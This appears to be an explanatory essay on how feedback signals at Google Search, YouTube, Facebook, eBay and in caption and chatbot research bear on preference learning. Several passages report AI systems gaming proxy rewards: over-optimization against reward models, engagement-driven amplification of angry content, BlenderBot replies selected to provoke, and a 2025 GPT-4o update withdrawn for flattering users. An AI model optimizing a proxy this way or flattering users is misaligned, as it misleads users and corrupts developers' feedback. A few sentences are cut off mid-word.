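# What human feedback in captioning, search and recommendation around 2019 revealed about preference learning at scale

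## The feedback signals of 2019 and what it means for preference learning to scale

Preference learning fits a model to human judgments so that it can predict, or learn to produce, what people will approve of. Its best-known use is in chatbots. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA among the developers that have used it since.

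The components of preference learning are older than chatbots. By 2019 Google had thousands of people judging its search results, video sites were choosing what to recommend partly from what viewers had already watched, and researchers were training captioning systems (programs that describe a photograph in a sentence) on people's ratings of the captions. All of them turned human reactions into numbers and then tried to raise those numbers. People disagree about how much we can learn about chat models from these earlier systems, and the answer depends on what "scale" means.

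### What people give a system

A feedback signal is anything a developer records from people and uses to grade or train a system. An explicit rating is a judgment a person gives when asked. In the simplest case, someone looks at a photograph with a machine-written caption and answers yes or no to whether the caption is good.

Google's search raters research each page before they rate it. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) uses the query "carrot cake recipe" as an example. The rater opens each page in the results and considers how easy the instructions are to follow and whether the site has useful extras, such as a calculator for doubling the recipe. Before rating the page, the rater also checks whether the author has cooking credentials or good reviews elsewhere. The rater's own taste should not matter. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*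 (2019) include a section headed "Raters Must Represent the User", so a rating is one person's guess about what other people need.

An implicit signal is behavior that a system logs without asking users for their opinion, such as watching a video to the end. Search engines log how long people stay on the results page, what they click, where the mouse hovers and whether they hit the back button. Douglas Oard, a search researcher who testified for the US government in its antitrust case against Google, thought search engines began using click data around 2005 or 2006 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 22 papers on language systems from 2014 to 2019 and found that few used direct human feedback, largely because it is slow and expensive to collect.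 Many used stand-ins, such as the sentiment or length of a user's reply.

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. The UK government's *Appendix I* on search quality describes a test of this kind that Google ran in July 2019, in which two hundred British consumers compared Google's results with those of another search engine. Against Microsoft's Bing, they preferred Google on 21% of queries and Bing on 1.5%, and judged the two about the same on 77%. The 77% matters because the standard mathematics of comparisons doesn't allow for "about the same". It doesn't allow for "both are bad" either, and most of the later language-model studies in Kirk and colleagues' survey did not offer that answer.

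### From judgments to a trained model

The process runs in a loop. For captions, developers collect yes/no answers from, say, ten people on each caption and average them, so a caption that eight people liked gets 0.8. They then train a reward model, which the captioning papers call a rating estimator, to predict this average from an image and its caption. The policy, which is the model that writes the captions, produces new ones. The reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy toward those that scored well. The developers then deploy the policy, and users' reactions become the next batch of feedback.

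Developers use a reward model because a policy in training produces far more text than any group of people could read. When the policy is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many systems use only part of this procedure. A developer can stop after averaging the human feedback and use the result to grade a product, or fit a reward model and use it only to filter out bad outputs.

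Search responds to user feedback very quickly. In *U.S.A. et al v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023), Oard described Instant Glue, a Google component that collects clicks, hovers and similar signals from only the last 24 hours and feeds them back into results in about ten minutes. His example was the query "nice pictures". People who search for it ordinarily want attractive images, but after a terrorist attack in Nice, France, they suddenly wanted photographs of the city, and the system could detect the change from what they were looking at. RLHF as Lambert describes it has no step that fast, since each round needs new comparisons, a refitted reward model and another training run.

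Comparisons need a bit more mathematics than yes/no answers, because a reward model has to output a score and a comparison doesn't contain one. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every output a score r and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The probability that a person picks A over B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A has a 73% chance of being picked. A gap of 3 would make it 95%, and a gap of zero would make it 50%. To fit the scores, developers minimize the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to the person's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, that loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. If ten people see the same pair and seven pick A, the total loss is lowest when the formula returns exactly 0.7, which needs a gap of about 0.85. Fitting the scores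 therefore averages the ten people's choices.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% chance that the first output is preferred as scores of 2 and 1. An average rating of 0.8 for a caption means that most people liked it, but a Bradley-Terry score of 2 means nothing without another score to compare it with, and the winner of a comparison may still be poor. The model also assumes that each output has one score for everybody, so it can't distinguish a population in which 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B from one in which everyone leans slightly toward A.

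A reward model is only a guess fitted to a limited set of examples, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will find outputs that it overrates. Over-optimization means training so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. The common brake is a KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. Instead of maximizing reward alone, training maximizes

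average reward − β × (KL distance between the policy and the model it started from).

The policy loses points for writing things the starting model would have been unlikely to write. If the policy now produces an output ten times as often as the starting model did, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 10, which is about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points of reward, so the change is only worth making if the reward model scores the output at least that much higher. Lowering β lets the policy move further from the starting model to raise its score, including in places where the score is wrong.

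### How Google computes its IS score

Google had the most developed explicit rating system of the period, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from the antitrust trial. Its main metric is the IS ("information satisfaction") score. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president for search, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) that about 16,000 raters worldwide produce it (Sullivan's figure in 2020 was more than 10,000). After studying a 160-page manual and passing a test on it, raters judge whether results are relevant to the query and come from reliable sources. Google combines their judgments into a score for each query, then combines the query scores into a single score from 0 to 100 for the whole set.

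The queries are a random sample of what people typed. Oard described a test set of about 5,000 queries that Google withholds from its engineers because they might unintentionally tune to it. In the version called IS4@5, raters score the top five positions on the page, and search features such as maps count as positions alongside ordinary links. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023) gives the weights, from the top position down, as 1.00, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20, which is one divided by the position.

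If the score for a query is simply the weighted average of its five results, these weights put about 44% of it on the first result and about 9% on the fifth. If two results worth 90 and 40 points are in the wrong order, swapping them raises the query's score by about 11 points in the first two positions and by about 1 point in the last two. An engineer who wants a higher IS score should therefore spend most of the effort on the top of the page, which is sensible if users mostly look there.

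What a point is worth is harder to say. Nayak's yardstick was that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would cost about half a point. Google gave British regulators a similar figure, 0.6, and also told them that its lead over Bing in American tests between 2017 and 2020 averaged 7.3 points, or roughly twelve Wikipedias. I̶t̶

 is not obvious how to square that with the side-by-side test of July 2019, in which people saw no difference on 77% of queries. Both results can be honest. A trained rater with a manual notices things that a consumer glancing at two pages doesn't, and a gap in one signal need not look like a gap in another.

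Google used the raters' judgments both to grade search and to train it, an arrangement that RLHF later made standard. In Google's public account, Sullivan wrote in 2020 that a rating "does not directly impact" how a page ranks, and that ratings in aggregate measure how well the systems work. Oard's list of ranking components, from the trial evidence, shows that Google also fine-tuned two of them, RankBrain and DeepRank, on IS rating data, and set the parameters of a third, Navboost, by trying to maximize the IS ratings of the rankings it produced. The two accounts are compatible, because a rater's score for one carrot cake page does not move that page but does help to fit the functions that rank every page. Google's staff knew the score was a proxy. An internal document from 2021, which Oard quotes, reads: "IS4 is an approximation of user utility-- treat it as such."

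### Four things that can grow

"Preference learning at scale" can mean four different things, and an early system may be informative about one of them and silent on another.

One way for preference learning to scale is to collect more feedback, with more raters, ratings and logged clicks. Search had plenty of feedback in 2019. Sullivan counts 383,605 search quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side experiments with raters that year, plus more than 17,000 experiments on live traffic. These contributed to about 3,600 changes to the search engine.

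Most of the 2014 to 2019 papers in Kirk and colleagues' survey used recurrent neural networks, which predate the transformers behind today's chatbots. Evidence from that period can't show what happens when the policy, or the reward model that scores its outputs, becomes thousands of times larger.

Scaling can also mean optimizing more strongly against the feedback score. KL distance roughly measures this, and Lambert writes of researchers deciding how to use a "KL budget". Computing time is a cruder measure. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning for its R1 model, and Lambert reports that single experiments in 2026 can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Much of this newer training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, so these figures overstate the increase in optimization against human judgments.

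Finally, more people can use the system. Google was already handling billions of searches a day, including 150 to 200 billion a year in the UK. With that many users, a small flaw in the signal affects many people, and website owners have a strong reason to work out what makes a page rank higher.

Search and recommendation were mass products, so their record is most useful for studying the amount of feedback and the number of users. The captioning work was research meant to support a product. It was technically more similar to a chatbot because it had a reward model and a policy that wrote its own sentences, but it had no large public to react to its captions or exploit them. With chat models, all four kinds of scale rose within a few years, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a given failure. This difficulty is the best reason to study older systems in which only one or two kinds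 of scale were large.

### Whether recommenders were an early case

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued in 2019 that recommender systems were already an alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. They said these systems optimized measures of engagement that diverged from users' real interests, and that fixing them would be worthwhile in itself and good practice for aligning stronger AI. Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made a similar argument in 2020. They collected cases in which companies had changed recommenders to serve values such as well-being or accuracy, and noted that the companies tended to fix one problem at a time and seldom involved users. They looked to alignment research for methods that could learn values from people more directly.

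Others emphasize what is new. Lambert's short history of RLHF runs from agents that people scored by hand, through Atari games, to language models, and omits search and recommendation. Kirk and colleagues found that none of the 22 early papers in their survey aimed at alignment with human values. Those papers sought text that people would prefer, mostly in translation and dialogue. The survey excluded systems that combine images and text, so it does not cover captioning. Neither work argues that recommenders have nothing to teach, but there is a serious technical reason to doubt that their lessons apply to language models. A recommender chooses among videos that other people made, while a language model composes its answer and can produce text unlike anything a rater has ever judged.

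The disagreement turns on where the failures come from. If they come from the proxy, from the fact that clicks and ratings are not the same thing as benefit, then any system that trains on a proxy should show them and the recommenders' record is direct evidence. If they come from the policy's freedom to write whatever scores well, a ranking system could run for twenty years without revealing them. My

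opic measures, such as a single click, are a fault in the proxy. An answer worded to fool its reader needs a policy that can write.

### From 2017 to 2022

Lambert dates most of the language-model steps in this sequence.

- 2017: Paul Christiano and colleagues train agents to play Atari games from people's choices between short clips of play.
- 2018: Researchers begin to propose reward models as a general way to study alignment.
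- 2019: Google revises its rater guidelines in May. Vendrov and Nixon publish their argument about recommenders. Google researchers train a captioning system on people's ratings, and Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tune a language model on human comparisons.
- 2020: OpenAI applies the method to summarizing text. Stray and co-authors connect recommender practice with alignment research.
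- 2021: OpenAI extends it to a model, WebGPT, that answers questions with the help of a web browser.
- 2022: OpenAI publishes InstructGPT, which sets the standard recipe of example answers, a reward model and reinforcement learning. In November it releases ChatGPT, trained with the same methods apart from slight differences in how it collected the data.

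## Choosing what to count: clicks, watch time, stars and surveys

A recommender trained on clicks learns to predict clicks. If people click on a title that exaggerates what is in the video, the system learns to recommend more videos with titles like it. Developers therefore have to choose which human reactions to train on before they deal with raters or optimization. Video sites and social networks have made that choice in public view for longer than anyone else, and they have changed it several times.

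### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

YouTube's earliest recommendations, in 2008, were the same for everyone. *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) describes a single "Trending" page that ranked videos by popularity and that not many people watched. YouTube then personalized its recommendations and mainly used clicks to judge what each viewer wanted.

By 2011 the company had noticed that people often clicked on videos without really watching them. It gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of that year's Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a thumbnail that seems to show the match, finds someone in a bedroom talking about it, and tries another video with the same result. Because the fan clicks again after each wrong video, a page of misleading thumbnails can collect more clicks than a page with the right video at the top.

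In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its signals. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the change raised retention (how reliably people come back) over the longer term. The paper grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, who had mostly found that long or effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, matter more for retention than quick ones, such as writing a short comment or glancing at an item.

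Watch time is also flawed because people watch things they later wish they hadn't. The YouTube post's author admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube responded with a survey that asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It also introduced a measure called valued watch time, which counts only the minutes people spend on videos they rate four or five. If someone watches a 40-minute video and gives it two stars, then a 20-minute video and gives it five, the watch time is 60 minutes and the valued watch time is 20.

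Hardly anyone fills in a survey after every video, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it has to predict how everyone else would respond. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions. For most viewing, then, "valued" means that a reward model predicts the viewer would have given a high rating.

Cunningham and colleagues report that one unnamed platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual survey answers at about 0.2. At that level, the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. If the model rates a video one standard deviation above average, the actual answer will be, on average, only a fifth of a standard deviation above average. Some of the shortfall is noise in the answers, which no model could predict. A weak tilt toward better videos can still be worth having over billions of recommendations,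 but the model's predictions are a poor guide to whether a particular person liked a particular video.

The wording of the question matters too. Several workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale, in which case a cutoff at four stars excludes very little. This is why one YouTube survey offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". But surveys have an advantage over clicks and likes because the platform chooses whom to ask. A small share of users produces most of the likes and comments, and a random survey can reach the majority who rarely leave either.

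YouTube does not always recommend videos that viewers rate highly. Someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company says it doesn't want to recommend it. For news and information, it therefore pays evaluators to judge how accurate and authoritative videos are, trains a model on their judgments, and demotes videos the model classes as "borderline". This method resembles Google's use of search raters much more than it resembles counting clicks. YouTube reports that the demotions cut US watch time on borderline videos recommended to non-subscribers by 70% in 2019.

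After an earlier demotion of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group, according to the account that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Platforms typically run launch experiments for one or two weeks, so a team that judged this change by watch time on the usual schedule would have dropped it.

### How YouTube combines its signals

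A company with several signals has to decide how much each one counts. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube did this for the suggestions beside a playing video.

Several retrieval algorithms pull out a few hundred candidates, such as videos on the same topic as the current one or videos that people often watch with it. For each candidate, a neural network then predicts the viewer's engagement, including the probability of a click and the time the viewer would spend watching. It also predicts satisfaction, including the probability of a "like" or a dismissal and the rating the viewer would give. The engineers train the yes/no predictions with the same logarithmic loss used for Bradley-Terry scores, and the predictions of quantities such as time with squared error.

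All these predictions share part of one network, so an adjustment that improves the click prediction can worsen the rating prediction. Zhao and colleagues therefore split part of the network into "experts", small subnetworks that each prediction can weight differently. In live tests, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey satisfaction by 3.07% compared with a smaller network without experts. A conventional network that needed as much computation as the eight-expert version raised them by only 0.1% and 1.89%.

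YouTube then combined the predictions into one score by what the paper calls weighted multiplication, and sorted the candidates by that score. Engineers tuned the weights by hand. Zhao and colleagues do not print the formula, but a standard version raises each prediction to the power of its weight:

score = (predicted minutes)^a × (predicted stars)^b.

Here are two invented videos under two settings of the weights.

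| | Predicted minutes | Predicted stars | Score with a = 1, b = 1 | Score with a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 10 | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Video B | 6 | 4.5 | 27 | 121.5 |

With equal weights, the viewer sees A first. Doubling the weight on stars puts B first, and the order flips when b passes about 1.26. The predictions are equally accurate in both cases, and the viewer's taste hasn't changed. The order depends on an engineer's judgment about how many minutes a star is worth, which the engineer could not have derived from the logs.

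The last component corrects for position. People click more on videos near the top of a list partly because of where they are placed. A model trained on those clicks will overrate the top videos and keep them there, where they collect more clicks. Zhao and colleagues add a small side network that uses the video's position and the type of device to compute a correction. The model adds this correction to the main network's score before converting the total into a probability. Suppose viewers click on a video 27% of the time when it is in first place, which corresponds to a score of −1 on the logistic scale. If the side network attributes +1 to being first, the main network's score is −2, which corresponds to a click probability of 12%. When YouTube ranks new candidates, it leaves the position out and uses the main network's estimate.

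This correction raised the engagement measure by 0.24%, whereas feeding the position straight into the main network lowered it by 0.07%. The correction separates the effect of the slot from the appeal of the video, so it can't help with clicks that viewers regret when the appeal itself is the problem, as it was with the Wimbledon thumbnails. The paper acknowledges this gap between behavior and what it calls "true user utility". It also reports that better predictions on logged data often failed to produce better results with live users.

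YouTube has since worked on the hand-tuned step. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a system that learns how to combine short-term predictions to raise long-term satisfaction. It is designed to keep the trade-offs between objectives stable when engineers add a feature or change the network, because otherwise a routine upgrade could have the same effect as changing b. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) shows that the watch-next panel still uses many separate predictions. Its engineers had just added four more, including ones for likes, dislikes and subscriptions, to help train the shared network. They measured the effect on all of YouTube, because a panel can gain viewers by taking them from the homepage.

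### Facebook's points for comments and anger

YouTube has published only the shape of its formula. For Facebook, leaked documents supply the weights themselves, along with what employees thought of them.

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favor posts that people would want to discuss with friends, such as a request for advice. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced the change and warned publishers that their reach might fall. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people. The change also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes memos showing that comments, likes and reshares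 had declined through 2017, and that the company feared people would eventually leave.

The internal point system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare with text. Multipliers then adjusted the score for whether the people involved were friends or strangers. Before multipliers, 34 significant comments were worth more than 1,000 likes. Comments counted the same whether people were comforting a friend or insulting each other. That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook about the success of one of his own site's posts, a list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

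The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down, and internal researchers found misinformation and "toxicity" unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019, two of the researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team said the new algorithm had led it to raise its share of negative posts from half to 80%. The party and BuzzFeed both had an interest in blaming Facebook, though Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India.

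Facebook also ran an experiment that kept some users on the old ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report the results from leaked documents. The new ranking raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being after six months. This is fairly good evidence that the new ranking didn't harm individual readers, but it can't rule out the damage that the Polish party described. A party that turns negative because of the new ranking publishes the same negative posts to everybody, so users on the old ranking get them too, and the comparison between the two groups misses the change.

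Facebook's angry emoji shows how much a count can differ from what users mean by it. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that from 2017 Facebook treated every emoji reaction as worth five likes, on the theory that it took more effort and showed stronger feeling. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click "angry" on things they disliked. Anyone who followed that advice added five likes' worth of support for showing similar posts.

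One employee had warned early on that favoring controversial posts could let in spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation. The cuts came slowly:

- 2018: all emoji reactions drop from five likes to four.
- Spring 2020: for civic and health posts, Facebook reduces the weight on how likely a post is to travel down long chains of resharing.
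- 2020: all reactions drop to one and a half likes. In September "angry" goes to zero, while "love" and "sad" rise to two.
- 2021: for political posts, Facebook removes the boost for predicted comments and shares.

Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the resharing fix to all posts if it reduced MSI much. But when Facebook finally cut the weight on anger to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and the documents record no loss of activity. At least for this weight, the trade-off that had delayed the fix for more than a year did not exist.

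Facebook's scores also had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion. One way Facebook demoted harmful posts was to halve their scores, which left those with the highest scores at the top of the feed.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Facebook's surveys and engagement figures gave conflicting results, but they came from different people at different times. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two signals on the same people and posts in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked questions about every tweet,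 including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm picked, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets from the same accounts. They also judged the algorithm's political picks to be much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

None of these preference gaps is large, and the overall gap favors the algorithm. Engagement does carry information about what people want. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform. For example, Twitter users whom the company had left on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The problems are concentrated in certain kinds of content, especially politics, so an average over all posts hides them. Two other platforms at the workshop said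 they rank political and health posts by different rules, as Facebook does.

Milli and colleagues also tried re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had asked for. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A real feed might do better, because a platform has far more than 20 tweets to choose from, perhaps including some civil ones from opponents. Still, people may ask for a feed that is more comfortable but no fairer to their opponents.

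A company that surveys its users still has to choose the question. Workshop participants got noticeably different answers when they asked whether a post made someone angry than when they asked whether it would make other people angry. Former Facebook employees have said the company settled on asking whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. In that case the question partly served to justify demotions Facebook already wanted to make.

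Some of the best evidence for looking beyond engagement comes from a long experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality adjustments, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. Several platforms also told the workshop that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention. However, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this, and not every survey question worked.

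### The eBay study, where the stars failed

Asking people is not always better than watching them, and the standard example is a translation study at eBay. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to improve eBay's English-to-Spanish translations of product titles, first with users' star ratings and then with what users had typed and clicked.

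The site invited shoppers to rate translated titles from one to five stars, without telling them what the stars meant. This produced 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). One title for bean seeds got one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts. The researchers could not tell whether shoppers were rating the translation, the photograph, the product or their experience with the seller. The experts hardly agreed with one another either, which suggests that star ratings are a poor way to judge product titles, even when experts give them.

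Training on the star ratings did not improve the translation model. The researchers measured quality by BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much of its wording matches a reference translation. The starting model scored 28.38. Training directly on the ratings gave 28.19, and so did training on randomly shuffled ratings. In a second attempt, the researchers trained the model to imitate only the five-star translations, and it scored 34.35. A random selection of the same size gave 34.16, and using every logged translation gave 34.47. The improvement came from training on product titles, which the starting model had never seen.

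The behavioral signal combined clicks with the words shoppers had searched for. When a Spanish-speaking shopper types a query, eBay translates it into English, finds products and translates their titles back into Spanish. If someone types "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicks on a title that uses "cerradura", another word for lock, the log still records the shopper's own word for it. The researchers rewarded the model for using words from the queries of people who had clicked on the product. The share of query words that appeared in the translated title rose to 68.1%, compared with 63.2% for a model that imitated the same logged translations without the reward.

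Implicit feedback succeeded where explicit ratings failed, as the abstract says, but the clear gain was in query matching, which the researchers had trained for. The gain in BLEU was statistically significant but tiny, at 34.52 compared with 34.39 for plain imitation of the same logs. The researchers also had to combine the reward with ordinary training, because otherwise the model would have learned to output nothing but query words.

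So the study is weak evidence that behavior is generally a better signal than ratings. It does show that a signal is useful to the extent that it carries information about what the developer wants to improve. Shoppers' queries contained the right Spanish word, while their star ratings carried almost no information about the translation. At YouTube, ratings were more informative than watch time because a five-star rating distinguished time well spent from time wasted, which the number of minutes did not.

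### The same signals in chat

The early RLHF systems avoided most of these problems. Their developers paid people for pairwise comparisons, so raters had no thumbnail to click and no reason to linger. But the raters were judging answers to somebody else's question, and every judgment cost money. Once a chatbot has millions of users, it collects signals like the old ones for free. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, write long or short replies, and come back the next day or don't. A thumb is an explicit rating, but only some users choose to give one, so it has the same selection problem as a like. Conversation length and return visits closely resemble watch time and retention.

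Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested what can be learned from such signals. They used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had put online, together with the users' messages. They labeled each bot reply good or bad according to what the user did next, such as whether the user answered at all or wrote at least 20 words. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far. For each new reply, the chatbot generated 20 candidates, and the researchers kept the one the classifier scored highest. Crowdworkers compared these replies with the original BlenderBot's, and a language model checked them for undesirable behavior.

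| What the classifier learned to predict | Lead over the original in human comparisons | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Next message has at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Next message has at least 5 words | +5.0 points | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Next message is joyful, with at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

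Selecting answers for whether they would get any reply produced the most controversial answers, and crowdworkers liked them no better than the originals. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people is one way to make them respond, as Facebook's staff had found with comments. The researchers could not train a usable classifier for the total length of a conversation, so these results concern proxies for length. Picking the best of 20 candidates is also a mild form of selection that leaves the model's weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning on the same signal could have a much stronger effect.

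The 20-word signal is the most worrying in the table because it won the human comparisons by the widest margin but also made the chatbot unfriendly more often. A developer who looked only at the win rate would have shipped it. Joy did best on both behaviors, but it isn't safe either. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects people need to discuss. Replies selected for joy were also rated insincere slightly more often than the originals, at 22.5% against 20%, so a company that trains hard on users' pleasure may get a chatbot that flatters them.

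By 2025 large chatbot companies were training their models on such signals. That April, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had been trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its rewards. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

In chat, as in recommendation, a behavioral signal needs to be checked against a different kind of signal, both on average and for particular kinds of output. YouTube learned to check watch time against surveys, and Facebook found out what its MSI score rewarded through its own surveys and content studies. In the BlenderBot study, detecting the problem required a separate count of unfriendly replies. Such problems develop faster in chat. Facebook's ranking could only promote angry posts that people had written, and publishers and political parties took months to work out what it favored. BlenderBot generated its own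 candidates, so provocative replies were available as soon as the classifier began to score them higher.

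## How steady raters are: disagreement, shortcuts and drift over time

After a developer has picked a signal, such as a yes/no answer about a caption, the raters' answers can still be unreliable. Raters may disagree about the same caption, all make the same mistake, or judge more strictly in June than they did in January. Hiring more raters fixes only some of these problems, though people tend to call all of them noise.

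A rough way to separate the problems is to write

rating = quality + blind spot + drift + individual difference.

Quality here means whatever the developer wants to measure. A blind spot is an error that raters share, for example because none of them can check a technical claim. Rater drift is change over time in how raters judge. Individual difference covers the rest, including inattention, mood and honest disagreement about what is good.

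Averaging reduces only the error that comes from individual differences between raters. Suppose 70% of all possible raters would say yes to a caption. The average of ten answers will typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.14, and the average of a thousand by about 0.014. If the raters share a blind spot that adds 0.1, the average of a thousand answers will still be about 0.1 too high.

### Ten volunteers per caption

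Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues (2019) at Google had good reason to worry about consistency, because they asked volunteers a very loose question. For *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations*, they sampled 16,000 photographs, dropped those with faces, and used several models to caption the rest. Volunteers on Google's crowdsourcing platform saw a photograph with a caption and answered "Is this a good caption for the image?" with yes, no or skip. The resulting Caption-Quality dataset holds about 600,000 answers, up to ten for each of roughly 65,000 captions. The researchers threw out captions that more than two people had skipped, averaged the remaining answers for each caption, and rounded the average to the nearest eighth. For one picture of a yacht, "a general view of atmosphere" scored 0.375 and "this is a picture of a yacht" scored 0.75.

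Google didn't define "good" for the volunteers, which made the task quick and meant they needed no training, but another ten volunteers might have read the question differently. So the researchers had 509 captions rated again four weeks later, on a platform that roughly guaranteed different people would answer. The differences between the two scores had an average of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.212, and 85% of the pairs were within 0.25 of each other. Levinboim and colleagues concluded that the ratings were consistent and reliable.

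The results support a narrower conclusion, because two groups of ten raters with identical standards would differ by about as much as the researchers observed. If the true rate of yes answers is 0.7, a single answer has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An average of ten answers has a variance of 0.021, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 0.042, or a standard deviation of about 0.20. If two people in each group skip the question, leaving eight answers, the standard deviation rises to 0.23. Chance would also leave about as many pairs within 0.25 of each other as the researchers found.

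The repeat test found little beyond sampling noise, which suggests that ratings drifted little, but that noise makes a single caption's score imprecise. When two models generated "people walking along the beach" for the same photograph, one set of raters gave the caption 0.25 and another gave it 0.5.

Raters who ignored the captions and said yes at random 70% of the time would also have produced a standard deviation of about 0.20, so the differences alone can't show that the volunteers looked at the captions. There is better evidence that their ratings reflected caption quality. The researchers trained a filter on the volunteers' answers and tested it on a separate set of captions, which professional raters had judged for correctness and helpfulness. When set so that the professionals approved of 80% of the captions it passed, the filter kept 71% of the good captions, compared with 21% for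 a filter that used only how well text and image matched.

The repeat test is most informative about the average. With 509 captions, the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.009, so the volunteers as a group probably did not become more lenient or strict by more than about 0.03. But the test covered only four weeks, and the volunteers answered the same question about the same captions. A deployed system gets new captions whenever its developer updates the policy, and people who have read thousands of good ones may become harder to please. Each round also used different people, so the test couldn't show whether any individual had changed.

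It also could not detect a problem that all the volunteers missed. Levinboim and colleagues give the example of "Person in a sport event", which is correct but much less useful than a caption about an ice hockey player celebrating a goal. Volunteers answering the single question might give both captions the same score. They could all see the picture, unlike some of the people the captions were meant for.

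### Netflix in 2004 and Google's changing manual

Researchers already had clear evidence of drift over longer periods. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) analyzed more than 100 million star ratings that Netflix customers gave between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Early in 2004 the average jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Each point in the paper's graph averages 100,000 ratings, so if individual ratings vary by about one star, chance would move a point by only about 0.003 stars.

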